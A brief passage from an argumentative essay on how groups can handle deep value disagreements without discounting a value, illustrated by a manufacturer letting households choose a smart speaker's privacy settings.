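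Defenders of the premise could say that a group sometimes has to set a deep disagreement aside to get anything done. But the group can do this without discounting the value. It can look for an option that people accept however they rank the value, or leave the matter to individuals where no common decision is necessary. For example, a manufacturer could let each household choose its own privacy settings, although that would not settle what the speaker should do when it detects evidence of a threat to other people.
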